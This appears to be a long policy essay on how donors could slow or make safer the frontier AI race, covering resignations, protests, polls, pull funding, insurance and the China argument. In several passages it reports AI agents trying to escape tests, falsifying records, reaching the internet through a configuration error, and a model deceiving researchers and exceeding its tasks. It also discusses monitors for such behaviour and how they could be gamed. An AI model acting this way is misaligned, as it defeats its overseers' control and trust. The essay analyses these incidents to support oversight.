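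That decision made it easier to criticise OpenAI but did not directly slow it. It may also have helped prompt OpenAI to publish its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute noted in its summer 2025 index that OpenAI was the only company to have done so, and only after the press coverage.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved that year partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He said many executives and senior researchers played down their fears in public.

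His explanation closely fits the definition of a race. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they expected nobody else to behave responsibly and so believed they had to get there first. He was hopeful about cooperation because he thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American developers more feasible. He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

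Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Senior employees rarely say this about their own employer's work, and even more rarely in reply to someone who has just quit.

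Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's resignation. The resignation may have affected the piece's timing or tone, but Amodei had already signed the July letter that asked for a way to slow down. Coxon accepted that his leaving would not slow the race by itself, and there is no sign that Anthropic delayed a model because of it or that a donor helped him to leave.

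Donors who encourage resignations risk leaving a developer with staff who are less cautious on average, since the most worried people may be the ones who go, and the developer can hire replacements. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic at least lost some research time when he left. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may become less cautious without slowing down. Hubinger was able to make his criticism while still at Anthropic. Where employers allow this, it is probably better for both safety and the public than resigning.

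Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that several other leading developers had also abandoned their bans on military work. Staff can force a decision quickly but may have to keep up the pressure for years to make it last.

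### Open letters and protests

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no frontier developer announced one. A few weeks later, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also said the letter lacked technical detail, and he gave no sign that it had changed his plans.

The letter probably did more to make the subject respectable. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that autumn. Donors can't take credit for the summit, because ChatGPT's success had already put AI on governments' agendas, but officials could now worry about extinction without seeming eccentric.

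PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and volunteer lobbying for an international pause in advanced AI development. In 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, saying Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised. Google had published a safety report on the model before the protest and said it was keeping its commitments. After the protest, sixty British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter.

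ControlAI, based in London, approaches legislators one by one. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But the government had not introduced a bill, and politicians give up little by signing a statement when no vote is coming.

People who oppose data centres have had more concrete success. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The residents mostly worried about noise, water and electricity bills. They succeeded because a company needs a local permit to build a data centre, though it needs no permission to train a model. But the company can often build elsewhere. A donor who funded such campaigns to slow AI would be using the residents' complaints for another purpose, and could lose their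 trust once they found out.

Protests can also put people off. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff described experiments in which extreme tactics, such as blocking roads, made people less likely to support a movement. Participants also identified less with the protesters. But a disruptive group may help a more moderate one. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after climate activists blocked a motorway around London. People who became more aware of the activists' group tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

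AI campaigners could face a harsher reaction if the public associates them with violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone who had been involved with Stop AI, a group that blockades offices. Such episodes could hurt peaceful groups too, and they make it harder for AI companies' staff to side with protesters.

### What voters say and how much they care

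Campaigners often say the public already agrees with them. Polls mostly support this, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the open letter | 69% support |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause, after hearing that experts disagree | 51% support, 25% oppose |
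| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to ban the development of AI smarter than people | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should approach superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

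The first two polls were in the same month, and support for a pause was 18 points lower in the one that mentioned the disagreement. Support in a real political fight, with advertising on both sides, would probably be closer to the lower figure. Groups that campaign for limits paid for two of the later polls. All five polls came before the Hugging Face incident, which may have hardened opinion.

Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and most people had other worries. In the Rethink Priorities survey, about 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although 51% supported a pause. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, very few mentioned AI in the years up to 2025. A politician can safely ignore a majority whose members will vote on prices or immigration. Even in 2026, when AI was much more prominent, the national swing explained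 more of the election results than any candidate's position on AI.

Donors therefore gain little from showing again that the public agrees with them. They need voters who will reward or punish a politician over AI, and a frightening incident probably creates more such voters than advertising can.

### What the cage-free campaigns did better

Some of the same donors have paid for a pressure campaign whose results are easier to count. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to three groups pressing American food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The groups approached one company at a time, asked it to promise publicly to stop by a set date, and threatened to damage its brand with protests and advertising if it refused. More than a hundred companies made the promise within about a year. McDonald's had already done so in 2015, so the grants sped up a movement that was under way.

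The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 6% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024, partly because of state laws. California's law passed with 63% of the vote in 2018, when most shoppers were still buying cheaper eggs from caged hens. As with AI, people supported a rule even though they would not act on it individually.

The companies have also kept most of their promises. The Humane League, which helped campaign for them, reported in 2023 that companies around the world had met 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2022. That figure counts companies rather than eggs, so it gives a giant supermarket the same weight as a small restaurant chain. Several big American grocers later missed or postponed their 2025 targets.

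AI companies have a weaker record. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 of them on their voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the average score was about 53%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more. The record on promises to pause is even worse, because all four companies that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers named have retreated from theirs.

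A food company gives up much less by keeping its promise than an AI developer would. Cage-free eggs cost a little more, and the company can pass some of that on to its customers, while a developer that waits may lose the whole prize. An auditor can see whether a hen is in a cage, but developers haven't agreed on what to limit. The egg campaigners also had hundreds of targets, and each promise made the next easier to win because more competitors had the same added cost. There are only a few frontier developers, and the first to slow down takes the greatest risk.

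Partial success is also worth much less in AI. A great many hens are better off if 89% of food companies keep their word. But if eight of the nine companies in the July 2026 index (also 89%) kept a promise to pause, the ninth could still take the lead and cause a catastrophe that harmed them all.

Donors could still use the same method for smaller demands. A campaign might ask each developer to give outside testers at least four weeks with every new frontier model before release, starting on a fixed date. By comparison, Apollo had three days with Astra. The longer testing period would delay a developer somewhat but wouldn't make it lose the race, and anyone could check whether developers had complied by asking the testers.

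## Making caution cheaper through research, prizes and insurance

A developer that gives outside testers four extra weeks releases its model four weeks later. Making a system safer can also cost money and reduce its performance. If donors can reduce these disadvantages, a careful developer loses less ground to its rivals, and nobody has to force it to be careful.

In the first worked example, a lone Fast developer beat a Careful rival 80% of the time. If better tools let careful companies work more quickly, and that figure fell to 65%, the gain from rushing would drop from 20.5 to 7.75, but rushing would still be the better choice. Careful becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, only when the lone Fast developer's chance of winning falls below about 56%. Research that closes half the gap therefore won't end this race by itself, but it would make a law easier to pass, because a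 penalty of 8 would be enough to outweigh the gain from rushing.

Fernández Domingos and Han similarly argue from their experiment that good governance may have to make safe development viable under competitive pressure. But players who chose Safe always moved at two-thirds of the speed of those who chose Unsafe, so donors can't use the experiment to work out how much they need to reduce the disadvantage of caution.

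Donors mostly pay for research that anyone can use. If only one company could test its models in half the time, it might use the time saved to get ahead of its rivals, whereas a published method helps every developer. Companies also have less reason to fund such research, since their rivals would benefit without paying.

Donors who fund published research also do not have to guess which company is the careful one. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that subsidising a more safety-conscious developer does not reliably make the race safer unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors. This is because a company can spend part of any subsidy on performance.

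Companies may resist even a cheap precaution. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that the usefulness a company gives up is only one predictor of whether a precaution is politically feasible. Managers might reject a monitoring tool that costs almost nothing because its records could help somebody sue them.

### The largest research programmes

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Only part of this money makes safety cheaper for developers.

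Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. AI control is the search for safeguards that still work if a model tries to get around them.

Ready-made tests are probably the clearest example of making safety cheaper. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the funder's support for Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biological research. Evaluators now use both on frontier models before release, so developers don't each have to invent their own tests.

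Coefficient Giving is recruiting talent scouts to find founders for Project Tailwind and will pay a bounty for successful referrals, because it thinks the field lacks good people more than anything else. It wants AI to have safety institutions like aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators. It especially hopes to attract staff from frontier developers. As with resignations, their leaving could slow an employer or make it less careful, depending on the work they did.

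Coefficient Giving has also sped up its own decisions. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Moving faster makes sense if transformative AI is a few years away, but it leaves less time to ask whether somebody would have done the work anyway.

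Less of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for this purpose, though its sums look bigger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), its board chair, Bret Taylor, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year across medical research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Only one of the programme's four areas, AI model safety, deals with how the models themselves behave. The others are biological threats, cybersecurity and young people.

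Better defences against pandemics and hackers would make some disasters less harmful, whoever caused them, but wouldn't reduce what a developer spends on testing a model. The OpenAI Foundation's model safety programme could reduce that cost. It is meant to fund independent tests, industry standards and basic safety research, and to give grantees access to AI resources. According to the foundation's job advert, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the programme was still looking for its founding grantmaker.

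Developers pay into some shared programmes too. UK AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, has £27 million for its Alignment Project and has chosen its first 60 grantees. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn and several foundations.

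A grant achieves little if a developer responds by cutting its own safety work. Outsiders can't easily see whether this happens. Donors can reduce the risk by funding tools that every company wants but would prefer someone else to build.

### Paying only for results

Most of this money pays for effort, whether or not the research succeeds. With pull funding, donors make a binding promise to pay for a result once somebody delivers it. One form is a prize, and another is an advance market commitment, in which funders promise to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier that meets a published standard.

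In August 2026 the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, urged the new AI donors to use pull funding. It lists proposals worth $10 billion to $12 billion, from $12 million for sensors that check drinking water to several billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine. None concerns AI safety. The institute says pull funding works well when funders know what they need but not who can best supply it.

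Its main precedent is the $1.5 billion commitment that five governments and the Gates Foundation launched in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the funders added a subsidy of up to $3.50 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses. A company earned the subsidy only by selling vaccines that countries wanted to use.

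By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to a CGD author who designs such schemes. The commitment does not deserve credit for all of those lives, because poor countries would have got some doses without it. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and improved versions were approved or nearly ready when the scheme began.

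The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the two vaccines differ in other ways and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, which were already making large profits from the vaccines in rich countries.

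For AI donors, this is better evidence that a commitment can spread a nearly finished tool than that it can get a new one developed. The Gates Foundation contributed only $50 million of the $1.5 billion, so governments covered nearly all the cost.

### A commitment for a safety tool

Suppose donors want a monitor that catches AI agents trying to escape a test or falsify their records, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. They might offer $100 million on these invented terms:

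| Term | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Test | The monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions in a secret set of runs and raises no false alarm in 30,000 harmless ones |
| Safety cost | It adds no more than 2% to the cost of running the agents |
| Payer | A trust holds the donors' money and pays when independent judges confirm the result |
| Price | The inventor gets $20 million for passing, then $10 million for each frontier developer, up to eight, that uses the monitor on all its internal agents for a year |
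| Access | Any developer can license the monitor at a capped price |
| Expiry | After five years, unspent money returns to the donors |

The false-alarm limit is strict because a developer might run 100,000 harmless tasks a day. If 1% of them set off an alarm, staff would have a thousand alarms to check each day and would soon start ignoring them. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would have ten. A monitor with a higher rate than that would have less than a 5% chance of completing 30,000 harmless runs without an alarm.

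Most of the prize depends on adoption, much as the vaccine subsidy depended on doses. This gives the inventor a reason to make the monitor easy to use, and it keeps donors from paying $100 million for something no company wants. But the prize must also be large enough to attract inventors. A team that expects four developers to adopt its monitor would receive $60 million if it succeeded. If it gives itself a one-in-four chance of success, it can justify spending at most $15 million. A small team may not have that much to risk, so it would also need a grant or an investor.

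Inventors could train a monitor to recognise the kind of examples judges tend to write, without making it much better at catching real misbehaviour. Judges could respond by keeping the examples secret, replacing them often and paying hackers to find ways past the monitor. Staging realistic misbehaviour is harder, because models like Astra often suspect they are being tested. A monitor that catches staged escape attempts might therefore miss real ones.

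Developers might also install the monitor but ignore its alarms. The trust could withhold the adoption payments until embedded evaluators had checked what happens after an alarm. A frontier developer might also claim the money for a monitor it had already built for itself. Donors might accept that if the developer then had to license the monitor to its rivals.

There is no obvious body to run such a contract. The World Bank held the money for the vaccine scheme, and CGD proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to write standard contracts, hold funds and arrange independent checks. Donors would keep their money if every inventor failed, but they couldn't spend it on anything else in the meantime. Five years is a long time to set money aside if donors expect transformative AI sooner.

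Pull funding also doesn't work for results that nobody knows how to test. For example, donors can't usefully offer a prize for proof that a system much smarter than people will never turn against them, because a deceptive system could pass any test that anyone can now write. Grants to researchers still make more sense for such problems.

### What insurers could charge for

Insurance can make a developer pay now for a possible future loss. In the earlier example of a smaller accident, rushing made the accident 40 percentage points more likely, and damages of just over 51 cancelled the gain from rushing. An insurer covering those damages would charge a developer it knew was rushing about 20.5 more than a careful one. Even a chief executive who didn't care about a verdict in five years would have to pay the premium this year.

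This works only if the insurer can tell the careful company from the one that rushes. If it charges both the same, the company that rushes gets the benefit while the insurer pays for the accidents, which would weaken the deterrent that liability law provides. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers therefore need good tests, inspections and records of past accidents, and donors can help pay for all of these. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, already audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges cover for businesses that use them.

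Insurers are much less likely to cover a catastrophe. They normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a flaw in one popular model could hit thousands of customers at once. They also have no history from which to estimate the odds. If a $1 trillion disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year, but an insurer that collected it could not pay if the disaster came early. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together held less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025, according to the broker Aon. Insurance also could not compensate anyone for human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

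Nuclear power had a milder version of this problem. In the 1950s American insurers would together cover only $60 million of damage per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the total. That allowed companies to build reactors, but it also spared them the cost of the worst accidents. A similar deal for AI would help developers go faster. Insurance is more promising for accidents about as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the law makes developers pay for them.

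### When developers spend safety on speed

Cheaper safety can also backfire through what researchers call risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer with better safeguards may release a more dangerous system.

In the stag-hunt example, a tool that makes haste safer can raise the risk of catastrophe. If the two developers trust each other, both choose Careful and the risk is 5%. Suppose a new tool reduces the danger of being Fast but doesn't help a Careful developer, which already takes other precautions. The risk falls from 25% to 15% if one developer is Fast, and from 35% to 25% if both are. A developer with a Careful rival now expects 0.85 × 60 = 51 from being Fast and 47.5 from being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it expects 37.5 from being Fast and 34 from being Careful. Both developers therefore rush, and the risk rises from 5% to 25%.

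If the two had already been racing, the same tool would have cut the risk from 35% to 25%. A tool that brought the risk of an all-out race below 5% would have helped in both cases.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in a more general model. Two states compete to use a new technology first. In each period, they can use a version of it or wait and learn more. A more capable version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Making a version safer lowers the risk if neither state changes its plans, but it can tempt a state to use a version it would otherwise have avoided.

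Stafford and colleagues found that once a technology is safe enough, further improvements in safety always reduce total risk. That point comes sooner when rivals are more hostile. Rivals that care less about losing need a larger improvement in safety before they will use the riskier version, so small improvements are less likely to benefit everyone else.

Frontier developers already seem to be racing hard, which makes safety research look better on this account. But it could become riskier if donors help persuade the companies to hold back, through talks or public promises, because a safety breakthrough might then give one of them a reason to resume racing. A fixed legal limit would prevent this. The law Dario Amodei prefers would instead let companies build more capable models as their safety improved, so safety research would allow faster development by design. Donors who mainly want to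 avoid a catastrophe could accept this, as long as regulators measured safety correctly.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* asks users to imagine that every developer learns of a cheap new method that makes many, but not all, AI systems follow human values. Companies might then build systems they would previously have considered too risky, including some that the method doesn't work on. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, though it adds that such research can reduce risk in at least three other ways.

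Safety research can also help companies sell their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method partly as a step towards safer AI, and it later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the research helped later safety work and did little to speed up the industry, because cruder methods would have worked nearly as well commercially. Critics reply that ChatGPT's success started much of the present race. We can't know what would have happened without the method, but the episode should make donors wary of research whose main result is a more helpful product.

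Defenders of safety research reply that some of it is useful only to a developer that wants to be careful. A test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use to a company that would release the model regardless. However, few tools fit this description perfectly. A company can use Cybench to learn when a model hacks too well, or as a target for training a model to hack better. AI control makes it safer to use a model that nobody fully trusts, which may persuade a company to use it to help build the next one. Theorem, which Coefficient Giving supported, develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should. Its work could prevent serious failures, but it would also let companies hand more of their programming to AI.

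Donors can therefore ask what a proposed tool would do for a company that takes no other precautions. If it would make rushing safer or more profitable for that company, developers may respond by moving faster. Faster outside testing carries less of this risk, because a company that skipped outside tests would gain nothing from it. A method that found as much in three days as testers now find in a month would have improved Apollo's work on Astra without delaying OpenAI.

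## The case that slowing developers fails or does harm

Although hardly anyone objects to safety tests that cause no delay, measures that would slow AI developers have powerful opponents, including President Trump, much of the technology industry and some economists.

Marc Andreessen, one of the main donors to Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump making a similar point: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When Leading the Future launched in 2025, its leaders warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and keep American workers from benefiting.

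The strongest version of the case is that if a careful developer slows down, less careful ones take its place. If all American developers slow down, China takes the lead. If China slows down too, chips and ideas pile up until the slowdown ends, and AI then becomes much more capable all at once. Meanwhile, people die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and they count against different ways of slowing AI.

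### OpenAI's pauses and its rivals

Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over more of its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is a rare chance to check this.

The training pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks, though OpenAI's largest planned run did not start until 28 August. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help,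 but that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI's rivals kept working. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. But few customers seem to have left OpenAI, judging by data from Ramp, which handles cards and bills for more than 70,000 American businesses. The August figures below are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for September.

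| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | Nearly 40% | Nearly 44% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI gained more than a percentage point in September, the month of its second pause, while Anthropic hardly moved. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that xAI, a much smaller competitor, gained 0.6 points because its Grok Bot was popular. OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Businesses on Ramp spent 13% less on Anthropic's models in September than in August.

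These figures don't prove that pausing costs a company nothing. Customers buy finished models, and OpenAI had new ones to sell, releasing Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. A pause in training may reduce sales only months later, when the company's next model is late. GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone on sale in October, the month OpenAI stopped gaining, but one month is too little to show a trend.

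The data also have gaps. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, points out that Ramp's customers lean towards technology and that many large companies use other services. The shares are based on the number of businesses rather than the amount they spend, although 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Many businesses pay both companies, so one can gain customers without the other losing any.

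Investors have been less keen on OpenAI. By early December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. An investor in both companies blamed the difficulty on Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had also made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's loss, which would worry investors whether or not OpenAI had paused.

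OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gives no figure, and it has a reason to stress the disadvantage because it is asking for standards that would also bind its rivals. Its new monitoring may slow it more than the pauses did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing at about 20%. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored all its work this way could do about a sixth less of it, which is like losing two months a year. The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks.

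OpenAI's September pause made its own work safer even though no rival had promised to wait. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. So Anthropic did not simply use the time to pull ahead, either.

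A pause could set a company back much further once AI does most of the research. Rodriguez says a company that stops for a month now falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' worth of progress in that time. Its improved AI would then do the next round of research even faster, so the gap would keep growing after the pause ended. Nobody knows whether automated research will work this way, but developers who expect it to will be less willing to pause alone as it gets closer.

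Displacement is therefore a serious problem for measures that target one company, such as a board seat, a boycott or a campaign to persuade staff to leave. A common rule avoids most of the problem, at least among the companies it covers. In Gan's model, a pause by one company still has roughly a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, shares other critics' worry that such rules could protect the leading companies, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A leading company that pauses alone risks losing business to its rivals, while a badly designed common rule risks shutting those rivals out. The same slowdown can't do both.

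### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

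Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Rodriguez summarizes it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out conditions that matter. OpenAI would break its own rules if it used the clause in secret. And if every developer adopted and obeyed the same clause, no two could keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other.

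But the least careful developer could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. If it had almost none, the others could go almost as low. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's release raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. OpenAI might decide that weakening its own safeguards would add only half a percentage point, which hardly seems meaningful by comparison. If four more developers reasoned the same way, the five together would add 2.5 points.

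The framework can also slow OpenAI down. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified good enough safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had held back some training that August, and released Astra with stronger safeguards. So the rules that slow OpenAI have had a more visible effect so far than the clause that lets it relax them. But OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, and it can change either part at any time.

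The clause gives donors a reason to pay for testing of the least careful developers as well as the leaders. If nobody can show what safeguards a rival has, a company can more easily assume they are weak and lower its own.

### China and models anyone can download

Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would let China pull ahead, and his adviser David Sacks agrees. Whether they are right depends on how far behind China is, how much a given policy would slow American developers, and how much Chinese developers rely on American technology.

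The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, then measures how long the first Chinese model takes to match each new American high. In late 2025, it used the same kind of score to estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about three months. A year earlier, using other methods, it had estimated that gap at about a year. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between three months and seven shows how much estimates of the lag depend on the method and the period.

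These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. American companies also keep their strongest models private for a while, so the estimates don't include them. And if American progress has sped up since, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month gap now represents a larger difference in ability.

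Suppose China is seven months behind and its progress doesn't depend on America's. A law that slowed American developers by 10% would shrink America's lead by a little over a month each year, so the lead would last almost six years. A complete American pause would end it in seven months.

Most safety laws would slow developers only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that proposed rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times as large. This is a good answer to people who say that audits and safety plans will lose the race, but it also means that these rules won't help donors who want a real slowdown.

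Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in early 2025, trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, before those limits began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

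Gregory Allen of the same think tank told Congress that V3's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final, successful run of pretraining. The figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the computing needed to serve users. Many people had taken it as proof that chips no longer mattered.

China makes its own AI chips, but not enough of them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a guest says Huawei can link many chips into powerful systems, but this gives it little advantage if it can make only a few such systems. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

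RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the export limits have substantially slowed China even though the US government enforced them late. It explains that such limits can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can hold back a single training run, so a Chinese company can still occasionally produce an excellent model. 80,000 Hours (2026) claims that the US government could cut off most of China's remaining access with powers it already has.

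Chinese companies also learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic wants tighter limits on China, so it has an interest in making this accusation. But if the practice is common, slower American progress would also slow Chinese progress somewhat, and China would find it harder to take the lead than to catch up.

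A mild American slowdown with strict limits on chips would give China less than Trump suggests. A long American pause would probably give China the lead, and this objection applies most strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill. The risk of losing the lead also makes diplomacy and verification more valuable, because they offer a way for both countries to slow down together. But tighter chip limits make a joint slowdown harder because they add to Chinese distrust.

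Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has dangers of its own. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Fear of falling behind could make either country quicker to use force in a crisis. And if the winner loses control of its AI, it gains nothing from arriving first. Whether a slowdown is too dangerous therefore depends on how likely the reader thinks losing control is, compared with Chinese dominance.

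If a dangerous ability appears in a closed American model, an open-weight model may have it within a year, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Delaying the American model gives hospitals, banks and governments extra time to prepare only if the open-weight models are delayed too.

### A jump when the pause ends

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that building advanced AI sooner might make later progress more gradual, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. On this view, a pause lets the stock grow, so AI improves in one dangerous leap rather than in steps that people can learn from.

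Suppose developers normally double the number of chips in their largest training run every year and also learn to get three times as much out of each chip, so training becomes six times as powerful each year. A law then bans new frontier models for a year but lets companies keep buying chips and running small experiments.

| What keeps growing during the ban | Size of the first step afterwards |
|---|---|
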